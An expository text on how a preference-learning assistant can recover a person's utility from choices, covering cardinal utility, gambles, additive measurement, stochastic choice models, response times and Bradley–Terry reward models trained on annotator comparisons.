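An assistant that has nearly recovered her ranking may still have a poor utility function. If u represents her preference, so does 1 + u/k for every positive k, but as k grows this function approaches the constant 1, which represents total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give a version of this example in which the utility functions all have the same overall size, so normalising by size doesn't help.

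Mas-Colell proved in 1977 that one can assign a utility function to each continuous preference so that the functions converge whenever the preferences do, at least on the kinds of option sets considered here. His proof gives no practical method for constructing this assignment, so Chambers and colleagues look for familiar utility functions with the same property. For gambles over money, they set the utility of the worst amount to 0 and that of the best to 1. They prove that, for a large family of models of choice under uncertainty, the utility functions then converge whenever the preferences do.

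We can also measure each gamble by the sure amount of money that is just as good. Similarly, we can assign each bundle the number t for which it is as good as t units of every good. The principal who spends half her income on each good is indifferent between (6, 1.5) and (3, 3), so (6, 1.5) gets the number 3. This convention only selects one of the many utility functions that represent her ranking.

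The 2023 paper bounds the error in this last kind of utility function when answers are noisy. One version of the bound applies when the class has a finite VC dimension, all functions in the class share one limit on how fast utility can change with quantities, and the chance of picking the better option stays above a fixed level greater than one half. The bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of answers and d the number of goods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many answers with two goods, and about a million times as many with ten. The actual error may fall faster, but an assistant that assumes so little about her tastes cannot rely on that.

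### What a finite record settles for certain

Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, show that a finite number of answers is enough to establish any given strict preference, provided that the chooser's preferences are continuous and monotone and the questions come arbitrarily close to every possible pair.

Suppose the principal ranks bundles by a × b and the assistant wants to know how she ranks (4, 2) and (2, 3). The assistant may never ask about this pair, but it will eventually ask about one like (3.9, 1.9) and (2.1, 3.1). She picks the first. Since (4, 2) has more of both goods than the bundle she picked, and (2, 3) has less of both than the one she rejected, she must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 3).

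When two bundles are closer to a tie, the assistant has to ask about bundles more similar to them, so it cannot know in advance how many questions it will need. If the two are exactly tied, this method never settles how they rank. Kübler and colleagues also show that, with enough answers, the share of pairs left unsettled can be made as small as we like.

Purchases require a stronger assumption. In their 2022 paper, Kübler and colleagues assume that the buyer has a smooth utility function with strictly convex preferences, and that the bundles she buys come arbitrarily close to every bundle in some region. Then, if she strictly prefers x to y, a finite chain of purchases reveals it. Any fixed number of purchases still leaves some pairs unranked. A large enough number does, however, let the assistant predict her demand to within any chosen margin at all prices in a closed and bounded range.

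The earlier version of the paper replaces smoothness with a weaker Lipschitz condition on preferences, but points out that some such condition is necessary. Without it, she might have one of the two preferences in Mas-Colell's example, and no purchases would reveal which. No finite record of purchases can test the condition. If an assistant treats a comparison as settled by her purchases when GARP does not imply it, the assistant is relying on this condition as well as on the record.

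Kübler and colleagues extend their result to an observer who sees prices and each person's income, but only the total that everyone buys. Changes in individual incomes can be enough to separate one person's preferences from another's, but not always. Suppose the principal shares a kitchen with a flatmate, and the assistant sees only their combined shopping. If both maximise a × b, each spends half her income on rice. If instead the principal maximises (a + 1) × b and the flatmate (a − 1) × b, the principal buys half a kilo less rice and the flatmate half a kilo more. These changes cancel, so the totals are the same at all prices, as long as each can afford more than a kilo of rice. When the principal's income falls below that level, she buys no rice and the totals begin to differ.

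## When a ranking fixes the size of utility differences

Suppose the assistant has recovered the principal's ranking of three dishes, with curry above lasagne and lasagne above soup. Any utility numbers in that order fit the ranking, so the sizes of the gaps between them are still undetermined. A ranking can fix the numbers up to the choice of a zero point and a unit if the options have more structure and the assistant requires the utility function to treat that structure in a particular way. The options might be gambles, combinations of several goods, or dishes with money attached. For gambles, the assistant might require the utility of each gamble to be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. A utility function fixed to this extent is called cardinal.

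### Comparisons that the order already settles

*Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that some utility differences can be compared even when utility is ordinal, although economists often say that such differences have no meaning. If a person ranks lasagne between soup and curry, the utility difference between soup and curry is at least as large as the one between soup and lasagne under every utility function that represents the ranking.

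More generally, the order of four options a, b, c and d guarantees that u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as u(c) − u(d) in three cases:

1. a ≿ b and d ≿ c, so the first difference is not negative and the second is not positive.
2. a ≿ c ≿ d ≿ b, so the first difference is a gain that contains the second.
3. d ≿ b ≿ a ≿ c, so both differences are losses and the second contains the first.

Baccelli checks all 24 strict orders of four options and finds that eight leave the comparison open. In these eight, the two steps go in the same direction and either follow one another or partly overlap. With the three dishes, the ranking leaves open only whether the step from soup to lasagne is larger than the step from lasagne to curry.

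### Why expected utility is unique up to scale and zero

Suppose the canteen also sells sealed boxes that contain curry with a known probability and soup otherwise. In an appendix to the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which someone ranks such gambles by expected utility. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy the independence axiom, which concerns mixing gambles.

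The function u inside the expectation is unique up to positive affine transformation. Any such transformation preserves the ranking of gambles, because if v = au + b with a > 0, then E[v] = aE[u] + b for every gamble.

For the other direction, suppose the expected values of u and of v both represent her ranking, and she strictly prefers curry (c) to soup (s). Take any dish x that ranks between them and let

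p = (u(x) − u(s)) / (u(c) − u(s)).

A box with curry at probability p and soup otherwise has expected utility u(x), so she is indifferent between the box and x. Since v represents the same ranking, v(x) = p v(c) + (1 − p) v(s). Substituting for p gives

v(x) = v(s) + [(v(c) − v(s)) / (u(c) − u(s))] (u(x) − u(s)).

The fraction in square brackets is positive and the same for every x, so v = au + b. If x is better than curry, some gamble between x and soup is exactly as good as curry, and solving for v(x) gives the same formula. The case where x is worse than soup is similar.

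This result does not make the numbers for gambles themselves cardinal. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that any strictly increasing transformation of the whole expected-utility formula still represents her ranking. For example, if we replace each gamble's expected utility with 10 raised to that power, the gambles stay in the same order.

| Dish | u | w = 10ᵘ |
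|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0 | 1 |
| Lasagne | 0.7 | 5.01 |
| Curry | 1 | 10 |

If we value a box at the weighted geometric mean w(c)ᵖ × w(s)¹⁻ᵖ, we predict exactly the same choices as with the expected value of u. But the larger utility difference is between soup and lasagne under u, and between lasagne and curry under w. Baccelli and Mongin call u relatively cardinal because it is unique up to positive affine transformation only if we choose to represent gambles by an expected value.

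### The standard gamble

The uniqueness proof also gives a way to measure utility, called the standard gamble. The assistant sets the utility of curry, the best dish, to 1 and that of soup, the worst, to 0. It then looks for the probability p at which the principal is indifferent between lasagne and a box that contains curry with probability p and soup otherwise. If p is 0.7, the utility of lasagne is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

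The method requires that exactly one such probability exists. Fayard (2023), in the lecture slides *Théorie de la mesure*, derives its existence from continuity and its uniqueness from a monotonicity axiom, under which people prefer a higher chance of the better outcome. Fayard shows how strong the continuity assumption is with an example that has three outcomes: winning two cents, winning one cent, and dying. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to be worth risking for the extra cent.

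The assistant is unlikely to find the exact point of indifference, but it can narrow the range by repeatedly halving it. It first offers a box with a 50% chance of curry. If her true utility for lasagne is 0.7, she takes the lasagne. She then takes the box at 75%, the lasagne at 62.5% and 68.75%, and the box at 71.875%. If she strictly prefers what she takes each time, these five answers place the utility of lasagne between 0.6875 and 0.71875, and seven would narrow the interval to less than 0.01. Halving never reaches 0.7 exactly, because 0.7 can't be written as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

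An interval is often enough to make a decision. Suppose another canteen has an 80% chance of still having curry and will otherwise have only soup, and she doesn't mind the walk. The assistant should send her there, since 0.8 is above the whole interval. With halving, one careless answer to an early question can exclude the true value, and later answers will then narrow the interval toward the wrong number.

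### Adding up utility across goods

Someone who never faces a gamble can still have a cardinal utility function if her options have several attributes. Her utility function for *a* kilos of rice and *b* kilos of lentils is additive if it has the form *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). Her ranking must then be independent across attributes, meaning that if two bundles contain the same amount of one good, changing that amount equally in both does not change her preference between them.

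With three or more goods, this means the way she trades rice against lentils can't depend on how much yoghurt she has. Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence then guarantees an additive utility function if her preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter to her. The possible levels of each attribute must also form a connected set, which for quantities means a range without gaps. Wakker (1988) shows in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that a further technical assumption of Debreu's is unnecessary. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey took a more algebraic approach, replacing continuity with the assumption that a change in one attribute can always be offset exactly by a change in another.

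With only two goods, independence is too weak, because anyone who always wants more of both satisfies it. The ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. For amounts a, b and c of the first good and r, s and t of the second, it requires that

(a, s) ∼ (b, r) and (b, t) ∼ (c, s) together imply (a, t) ∼ (c, r).

An additive utility function always satisfies the Thomsen condition, because adding f(a) + g(s) = f(b) + g(r) to f(b) + g(t) = f(c) + g(s) and cancelling common terms gives f(a) + g(t) = f(c) + g(r). Suppose instead that a consumer's utility from a bundle (x, y) is x + y + xy². She is indifferent between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both have a utility of 1, and between (1, 2) and (3, 1), which both have a utility of 7. The Thomsen condition requires (0, 2) ∼ (3, 0), but their utilities are 2 and 3. No additive function can therefore represent her ranking, even though she always wants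 more of both goods.

When an additive function exists under these conditions, it is unique up to a common scale and separate constants. If F(a) + G(b) also represents her ranking, then F = kf + m and G = kg + n for some positive k and any constants m and n. This is because a fixed step in rice can be used to measure steps in lentils. The principal who ranks bundles by a × b is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2), between (2, 2) and (1, 4), and between (2, 4) and (1, 8). The step from 1 to 2 kilos of rice therefore offsets an increase in lentils from 1 to 2 kilos, from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 8, so these three increases must add the same utility in every additive utility function. Smaller steps in rice give a finer scale, and continuity determines the values in between.

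The result is log a + log b, up to the changes just described. The product a × b represents the same ranking but isn't additive, just as 10 raised to the expected utility isn't an expected utility. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* treats gambles, choice frequencies and independent attributes with a single geometrical theorem about three families of parallel lines.

Dates can also serve as attributes. In 1937, Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spreads it over time to maximise total discounted utility. At an interest rate of zero and a discount rate of 5% a year, the person will spend so that the marginal utility of money rises by about 5% a year. If spending falls from £100 to £98 over a year, an extra pound adds about 5% more utility at £98 than at £100. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues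 that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and that his theory of discounting was a by-product. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a total.

Samuelson's method also requires the observer to know the discount rate, which choices between single delayed payments do not reveal. Someone who is indifferent between £100 now and £121 in two years may value money in proportion to its amount and divide by 1.1 for each year of delay. But squaring the amount and dividing by 1.21 for each year gives the same ranking of all single payments. The two rules disagree only about sequences of several payments, where the observer adds up the discounted value of each payment.

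### Money as the unit

If the principal's preferences are quasilinear, she ranks a dish x together with £m by v(x) + m. Suppose she is indifferent between curry alone and lasagne with £3, and between lasagne alone and soup with £1. Then v(curry) − v(lasagne) = 3 and v(lasagne) − v(soup) = 1 in every quasilinear utility function that represents her ranking. Because v is measured in pounds, it is unique up to an added constant if some sum of money can make up for the difference between any two dishes.

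As with gambles, strict choices only give bounds on the utility difference. If she chooses curry over lasagne with £2.90, but lasagne with £3.10 over curry, then curry is worth between £2.90 and £3.10 more to her than lasagne. This scale assumes that each extra pound adds the same utility. If we replace m with a curved function h(m), the assistant has to compare sums of money as well as dishes, and the result is again unique only up to a common scale and a separate constant for each function.

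### Too few options, or gaps between them

Uniqueness may fail when each attribute has only a few levels. Suppose a lunch is curry or soup with juice or water, and the principal ranks curry with juice first, then curry with water, soup with juice, and soup with water. An additive utility function fits this ranking if the gap in utility between curry and soup is larger than the gap between juice and water, whether it is 1% larger or a thousand times larger. If she were indifferent between curry with water and soup with juice, the two gaps would have to be equal and the function would be unique.

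*Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) relates uniqueness on finite sets to indifferences that supply linearly independent equations. With m main dishes and n drinks, there are m + n unknown utilities. We can choose one scale and two constants freely, so the assistant needs m + n − 3 independent equations, which is one for the lunches above and five for four dishes and four drinks. If the principal is never indifferent, the assistant has no such equations and can only narrow the range of each gap.

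On finite sets, an additive function may not exist even if the ranking satisfies both independence and the Thomsen condition. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, gives an example with four levels of each of two attributes, numbered from 0 to 3. The ranking includes the indifferences (0, 3) ∼ (1, 1), (1, 0) ∼ (0, 2) and (2, 2) ∼ (3, 0). If an additive function represented the ranking, adding the three corresponding equations would give (2, 3) ∼ (3, 1), but the ranking puts (3, 1) strictly higher. To rule out such conflicts in general, an observer has to check conditions that involve more and more comparisons.

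Gaps in one attribute can also leave part of the utility scale undetermined when the others vary continuously. Suppose the principal can have up to a kilo each of rice and lentils, values each at 1 per kilo, and is allergic to nuts. She ranks any meal without nuts above any meal with them. Rice and lentils together can add at most 2 to her utility, so avoiding nuts must be worth more than 2, but 3 and 3,000 fit her choices equally well. Gonzales describes this kind of uniqueness as "between ordinal and cardinal". If the principal ranks gambles by expected utility, her choices among gambles that include a small chance of nuts would reveal more about how much avoiding them is worth.

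### Do the numbers measure strength of preference?

The principal has now answered questions about gambles and about money, and the two methods disagree about which step is larger.

| Dish | Utility from gambles | Utility from money |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0 | 0 |
| Lasagne | 0.7 | 1 |
| Curry | 1 | 4 |

Her answers are consistent with each other, because they fit someone who maximises the expected value of φ(v(x) + m), where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0, φ(1) = 0.7 and φ(4) = 1. Each method gives its own kind of cardinal utility function, and it is not obvious whether either measures how strongly she prefers one dish to another.

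Economists argued about strength of preference before they had a theory of gambles to apply to it. Pareto began the discussion of whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another, but he thought such judgments too imprecise for science. In 1934, Oskar Lange claimed that someone who could rank all such changes would have a cardinal utility function. His proof was faulty, and Franz Alt supplied sound axioms in 1936.

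Basu (1982), in *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, later showed that Lange's claim depends on the set of options. It fails with only the three dishes, because we can lower the utility of lasagne from 0.7 to 0.6 without changing the order of any two differences. It holds if utility is continuous on a connected set of options. Some option then lies exactly halfway in utility between soup and curry, others lie a quarter and three quarters of the way up, and so on. Every function that ranks the differences correctly has to put these options at the same fractions of the way up. Basu defends the economists of the 1930s by arguing that they implicitly assumed an unrestricted domain.

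Roy Allen objected in 1935 that rankings of changes could come only from introspection, not from choices. Such rankings also yield a utility function only if the changes add up consistently. If each of two successive changes is at least as large as its counterpart in another pair, their total must be at least as large as the other pair's total. In 1938, Samuelson saw no reason why anyone's preferences should obey what he called "this arbitrary restriction". Fiévet (2022), in *On the shoulders of giants*, concludes that Samuelson and Lange disagreed less about mathematics than about how people think about changes.

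Baccelli replies that the comparisons settled by the order of the options already obey Samuelson's restriction and the other standard axioms for differences. An ordinal ranking lacks completeness, since it leaves some pairs of steps uncompared. This reply is only partial, because someone who compares the remaining steps may violate the restriction in doing so.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seemed to make introspection unnecessary. If the principal prefers lasagne to an even chance of curry or soup, then u(lasagne) > ½u(curry) + ½u(soup), which is the same as

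u(lasagne) − u(soup) > u(curry) − u(lasagne).

Many economists concluded that she prefers lasagne to soup more strongly than she prefers curry to lasagne. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Morgenstern realised that the word "utility" was unfortunate because it wrongly suggested a link to earlier economics.

In 1957, Luce and Howard Raiffa argued that rearranging the inequality adds no new meaning. The axioms concern only choices among gambles, so the differences describe her attitude to risk. She may strongly prefer curry to lasagne and still refuse the box because she hates the thought of ending up with soup. Daniel Ellsberg had made the related point in 1954 that the older economists had in mind introspective comparisons of satisfaction, while von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on choices under risk, and there was no reason to expect both to give the same numbers.

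One way to strengthen the link is to derive comparisons of utility differences from choices and test whether they are consistent. Wakker (1984) does this in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* for bets with unstated probabilities. Suppose the principal bets on a race between two horses. She prefers a bet that pays £4 if the first horse wins and £1 if the second wins to a bet that pays nothing if the first wins and £6 if the second wins. But when we replace the £4 with £9 and the nothing with £4, she prefers the second bet, which now pays £4 or £6, to the first, which now pays £9 or £1. Getting £4 instead of nothing on the first horse makes up for getting £1 instead of £6 on the second, but getting £9 instead of £4 does not. By this measure, the improvement from nothing to £4 matters more to her than the improvement from £4 to £9.

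Wakker proves that if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, comparisons of this kind never conflict if and only if some expected utility model with subjective probabilities fits her bets. If at least two horses matter to her, the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. The conflicts are observable, so she could fail the test. But a critic could still say she passes it because her attitude to risk is consistent.

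Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who worked on the theory of measurement, thought that choices could reveal strength of preference in several ways. With Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel, he tried to measure utility from even-chance gambles over small sums. Their participants cared whether a coin landed heads or tails, so they used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. Suppes later accepted that the data were inconclusive. He also considered using how often people choose one option over another. With Muriel Winet, he considered choices that involve no chance. In their example, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The trade she picks is supposed to be the one she values more.

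Baccelli and Mongin ask whether each proposal rests on real choices and whether its axioms are about differences in preference. Gambles involve real choices, but for Luce and Raiffa's reason their axioms are not about differences in preference. Only the trades meet both conditions. One objection to the trades is that someone has to be forced to choose between two that both make her worse off. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experimenters routinely put people in artificial situations, and that, given an axiom about reversing trades, the observer can ask about the corresponding improvements instead. They defend choice-based cardinal utility only cautiously, and the result is again only relatively cardinal, since the same trades could be represented by comparing ratios of another function's values instead of differences.

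Like the gambles, the trades measure strength of preference only under an assumption about how utilities combine. A housewife who trades the toaster ends up with a waffle iron and a waxer, and one who trades the waxer ends up with a toaster and a blender, so each is choosing between two pairs of appliances. Her choice reveals which improvement she values more only if the value of each appliance does not depend on which other one she has, and a waffle iron may well be worth less to someone who keeps her toaster.

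The assistant can choose among gambles for the principal without settling this dispute. If she ranks them by expected utility, the assistant can use 0.7 as the utility of lasagne and pick the gambles she would pick herself, whatever the number means. But to know how much she would mind getting lasagne instead of curry, the assistant first has to decide whether "how much" refers to the risk of soup she would accept to get the curry, the money she would pay for it, or a feeling that neither the risk nor the money measures.

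## What choice frequencies add

Suppose the canteen serves only curry and lasagne on 100 days, and the principal takes curry on 73 of them. No strict ranking of the two dishes explains all her choices, and a tie would fit any other record just as well. But the 73% may be informative, because if she had taken curry on 95 days, we would be inclined to think she preferred it by a wider margin.

Her choices may vary because she misjudges the dishes, because her tastes change, or because the assistant misses something she takes into account. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists who study sequences of choices usually assume the third cause, which makes someone who always takes the best option appear to choose at random. The cause matters to an assistant ordering for her. If the 27 lasagnes were mistakes, it should always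 order curry, but if she has lasagne on days when she has skipped breakfast, it should sometimes order lasagne.

### The Luce rule

Let p(x, A) be the probability that a person chooses x from menu A, and suppose that this probability is positive for every option on the menu. In 1959, Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio of p(x, A) to p(y, A) is the same for every menu that contains both x and y. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if she chooses curry twice as often as soup when they are the only dishes, she must still choose it twice as often as soup when lasagne is also available.

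The condition determines a formula. Fix an option z, give it a weight of 1, and let the weight w(x) of any other option be the odds that she takes x over z. On any menu with z, the probabilities are then proportional to the weights. If z is missing, we can add it without changing the ratios between the other options, so the same is true. Since the probabilities sum to 1,

p(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(y), where the sum is over all y in A.

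We could have given z any positive weight, so the weights are unique up to a common factor. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, treats these weights as the utilities. It is more common to use their logarithms, v(x) = ln w(x), which turn ratios into differences. For a choice between x and y,

ln [p(x, {x, y}) / p(y, {x, y})] = v(x) − v(y).

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Economists call the rule logit, and statisticians call the version for pairs the Bradley–Terry model. The common factor in w becomes an added constant in v, so differences in v are unique. Using v rather than w is a convention, so v is cardinal only in the relative sense that Baccelli and Mongin describe.

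The same rule follows from a model of noise. Suppose she takes the option with the highest u(x) + ε(x), where the errors ε are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution with spread s. Then v(x) = u(x)/s plus a constant. She takes the better dish 73% of the time if the utilities differ by 1 and the spread is 1, and also if they differ by 10 and the spread is 10. If she chooses curry less consistently this month, the assistant can't tell whether she likes it less or is paying less attention.

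Luce's condition is implausible when some options are very similar. Suppose a diner takes curry and lasagne equally often, and the canteen then offers the same curry in a second bowl. The condition implies that she will take lasagne a third of the time, but she will probably still take it half the time. Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using recordings of music as his example.

### What the assumed noise contributes

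Suppose she takes a over b 73% of the time and b over c 88% of the time. Under the logit rule, the utility differences are ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995 and ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.992. They add up to 2.987, so the rule predicts that she will take a over c about 95% of the time.

Louis Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise in 1927. If the noise in each utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, the differences are 0.61 and 1.17, the points below which 73% and 88% of a standard normal distribution lie. Together they predict that a is chosen over c 96% of the time. The table also includes two other symmetric distributions.

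| Noise in the utility difference | a − b | b − c | Ratio of (b − c) to (a − b) | Predicted a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (logit) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 95% |
| Normal (probit) | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 96% |
| Double exponential | 0.62 | 1.43 | 2.32 | 94% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 100% |

The rows use different units, so we can't compare 0.99 with 0.61. But the ratios of differences should not depend on the unit, and they vary between rows even though the observed frequencies are the same. So the assistant's estimate of the ratio depends partly on its own assumption about the noise.

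Offering her a choice between a and c could test the assumption, but logit and probit make similar predictions for that pair. Even if the 73% and the 88% were known exactly, it would take well over a thousand choices between a and c to distinguish logit from probit reliably.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

The assistant might assume only that the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution for every pair, which economists call Fechnerian noise. A larger utility difference then means a higher probability of choosing the better option, so the step from c to b is larger than the step from b to a. The two frequencies are consistent with any ratio above 1 between the larger step and the smaller one, and with any probability above 88% of choosing a over c.

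With a continuous range of options, this is enough to make utility cardinal. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Debreu assumed that whenever she takes a over b no more often than c over d, she also takes a over c no more often than b over d. He also assumed that the options have no gaps, so that every probability between two observed ones occurs for some option. He proved that some utility function then satisfies

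p(a, b) ≤ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≤ u(c) − u(d),

where p(a, b) is the probability that she takes a from {a, b}. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Suppose she prefers hotter curries and the canteen can make any strength. The assistant looks for a medium curry for which she chooses hot over medium exactly as often as she chooses medium over mild. The medium curry is then halfway between the other two in utility, whatever the shape of the noise. The assistant can build the scale by repeatedly dividing each half in the same way.

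This method relies on the noise being the same for every pair, which may be wrong. She will almost always choose curry with a free 10p coin over the same curry without it, because the second option has no advantage. By Debreu's measure, the 10p would then add more utility than switching from lasagne to curry, since she chooses curry over lasagne only 73% of the time.

If the noise can differ from pair to pair and need not be symmetric, choice frequencies don't even reveal which of two options is better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe this result as well known to specialists, and assume only that the noise averages zero. For example, someone might choose lasagne over curry 60% of the time because it is usually slightly better for her, even though curry has the higher average utility because it is much better on the other days.

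They illustrate this with a person who chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person's utility for an amount m is m^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, even though the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05.

However, this average depends on how we compare the person's utilities at different values of α. The formula m^α gives the payment of 1 the same utility at every α. If we instead use (m/20)^α, which gives the payment of 20 the same utility at every α, the sure payment has the higher average, again by about 0.05. The person makes exactly the same choices under both formulas, so we cannot use the frequencies to choose between them.

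The assistant can avoid these problems by assuming that the noise is symmetric for each pair, so that the option she chooses more than half the time is the better one. The disagreement-minimising estimator for noisy answers also requires the majority choice to be the better option.

### How long she takes to choose

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern in place of assumptions about the noise. In their model, the time a choice takes depends only on the size of the utility difference at that moment, including noise, and larger differences always lead to faster choices. Their method does not require knowing how much faster.

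Out of all the occasions when she chooses between x and y, let X(t) be the share in which she takes x within time t, and Y(t) the share in which she takes y within that time. If

X(t) ≥ Y(t) for every t,

then u(x) ≥ u(y) in every model of this kind that fits the data, and the preference is strict if the inequality is strict at some t. In other words, whatever time limit we set, she must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. Suppose she takes curry 60 times and lasagne 40 times. If she made 15 of the lasagne choices but only 10 of the curry choices in under a second, the condition fails.

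In the proof, choices made within a given time are those where the momentary utility difference exceeded a certain size. If the condition holds, differences above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y, so the average difference cannot favour y. The condition rules out the case where she usually prefers x slightly but sometimes prefers y by a lot, because she would choose y very quickly on those occasions.

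When the condition fails, the assistant can't conclude anything. But if the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the better option, so an observer who assumes a logit or probit model loses nothing by using it. The assumption about speed is more questionable, since she may take lasagne quickly out of habit, or slowly because she had to find her glasses.

*Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, tests whether a familiar violation of expected utility is only noise. Many people take a sure 16 over an 80% chance of 21, but a 20% chance of 21 over a 25% chance of 16. Someone who maximises expected utility with noise could do this by mistake, because the second pair is closer to a tie. In the experiment, 115 students in Zurich faced 18 pairs of gambles, 11 times each. The condition revealed a preference in almost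 90% of cases, and the response times showed that the reversal was often a genuine preference. For people with such preferences, the utilities an observer infers from gambles will depend on which gambles the observer uses.

The method can also show that no utility function fits. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* applied it to two datasets and found that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity could not be due to noise around a transitive preference.

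If the noise is symmetric, the assistant can also use response times to rank dishes she has never compared with each other. Suppose she chooses both curry and lasagne over soup more than half the time. For each dish, the assistant finds the time by which she has chosen it over soup in half of all trials. If she chose curry in 16 of 20 trials, this is the time of the tenth-fastest curry choice. With symmetric noise, half of the momentary differences are larger than the true difference, so this is the time she takes when the momentary difference equals the true one. The dish with the shorter time is therefore further above soup and ranks higher.

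*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), the published version of the paper, tested such predictions on real choices. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) reports that 81% of the predictions for new choices between snacks were correct. The 2023 paper also predicted choices between gambles in two other datasets, and 76% and 72% of those predictions were correct. The best of the standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, were right for 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when the paper used response times in a different way, which assumes Fechnerian noise, to predict choice probabilities.

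### Choices drawn from several rankings

The principal may have several rankings and use a different one each day, rather than having one utility function with noise. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak asked in 1960 which choice probabilities such a principal could produce. Another problem is to recover the probability of each ranking from these choice probabilities.

With three options, the assistant can do this if it knows the choice probabilities for every menu. For example, she takes x from {x, y} but not from {x, y, z} only on days when she ranks z first, x second and y third. The probability of that ranking is therefore

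p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, {x, y, z}).

With four options, the probabilities of the 24 rankings have 23 degrees of freedom, because they must sum to 1. The choice probabilities supply only 17 independent numbers: one for each of the six pairs, two for each of the four triples, and three for the full menu. Many distributions over rankings can therefore produce the same choice probabilities.

Suppose that on half the days she ranks the dishes a, b, c, d, and on the other half b, a, d, c. She then takes a and b equally often whenever both are available, and c and d equally often when the menu has only those two. If her rankings were a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d instead, the choice probabilities would be the same for every menu. But on days when she prefers a to b, she prefers c to d in the first case and d to c in the second. If the assistant sees her take a over b in the morning and has to order c or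 d for her that evening, it can't work out from the frequencies which to order. It would need to observe two choices on the same day.

### Reward models trained on human comparisons

AI developers use the Bradley–Terry rule to train reward models, which score the outputs of an AI system. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers adjust the reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses matches, as closely as possible, the log-odds of annotators picking one over the other. Developers then use the scores to train the system to produce responses that people would choose.

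As with v, we can add a constant to the scores without changing any prediction. The constant can differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. If a poem scores 5 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 3, that doesn't mean the poem is the better response. The scale of the scores also depends on how consistent the annotators are, so careless annotators make the differences between scores smaller.

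The comparisons must also connect the responses. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite and unique up to a constant exactly when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that someone picked over one in the other group. Developers rarely have this many comparisons for a prompt. A reward model fills the gaps by giving similar responses similar scores, so many of its scores depend on which responses it treats as similar.

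Whether the sizes of the differences matter depends on how developers use the scores. Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton argued in 2025 that the Bradley–Terry rule is not necessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several responses. But developers often train a system to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The sizes then affect the result, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

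When annotators disagree, even the order of the scores can depend on which pairs they compared. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses x, y, z and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. If they compare only x and y, x wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If they compare all three pairs equally often, x still wins 60% of its comparisons, but y wins 70%, because everyone prefers y to z. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then put y first, with a 58% chance of beating x.

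Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that training on pooled comparisons amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This can happen even if each annotator follows the Luce rule, because the pooled choices of annotators who disagree generally do not follow it. Suleymanov proves that a fixed mixture of two different Luce rules always violates independence of irrelevant alternatives on some menu.

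Pooling also loses information about how much each person cares. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x by 3 units of utility and 40% prefer y by 10, with the same logistic noise of spread 1. The first group picks x about 95% of the time, and the second almost never does. So x wins 57% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although y is better by 2.2 units on average, if we can compare utilities between people. The frequencies barely reflect how strongly the second group prefers y, because someone who prefers it by 10 units picks it hardly more often than someone who prefers it by 5. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025 that systems trained on such comparisons can give their users far less utility on average than the best available system would.

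Response times might recover some of this information. *Who Likes It More* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses them in surveys to reveal the preferences of groups and compare the strength of those preferences across populations. Developers could time their annotators too, but much of that time would be spent reading, and a long response takes longer to read whether or not the annotator likes it.

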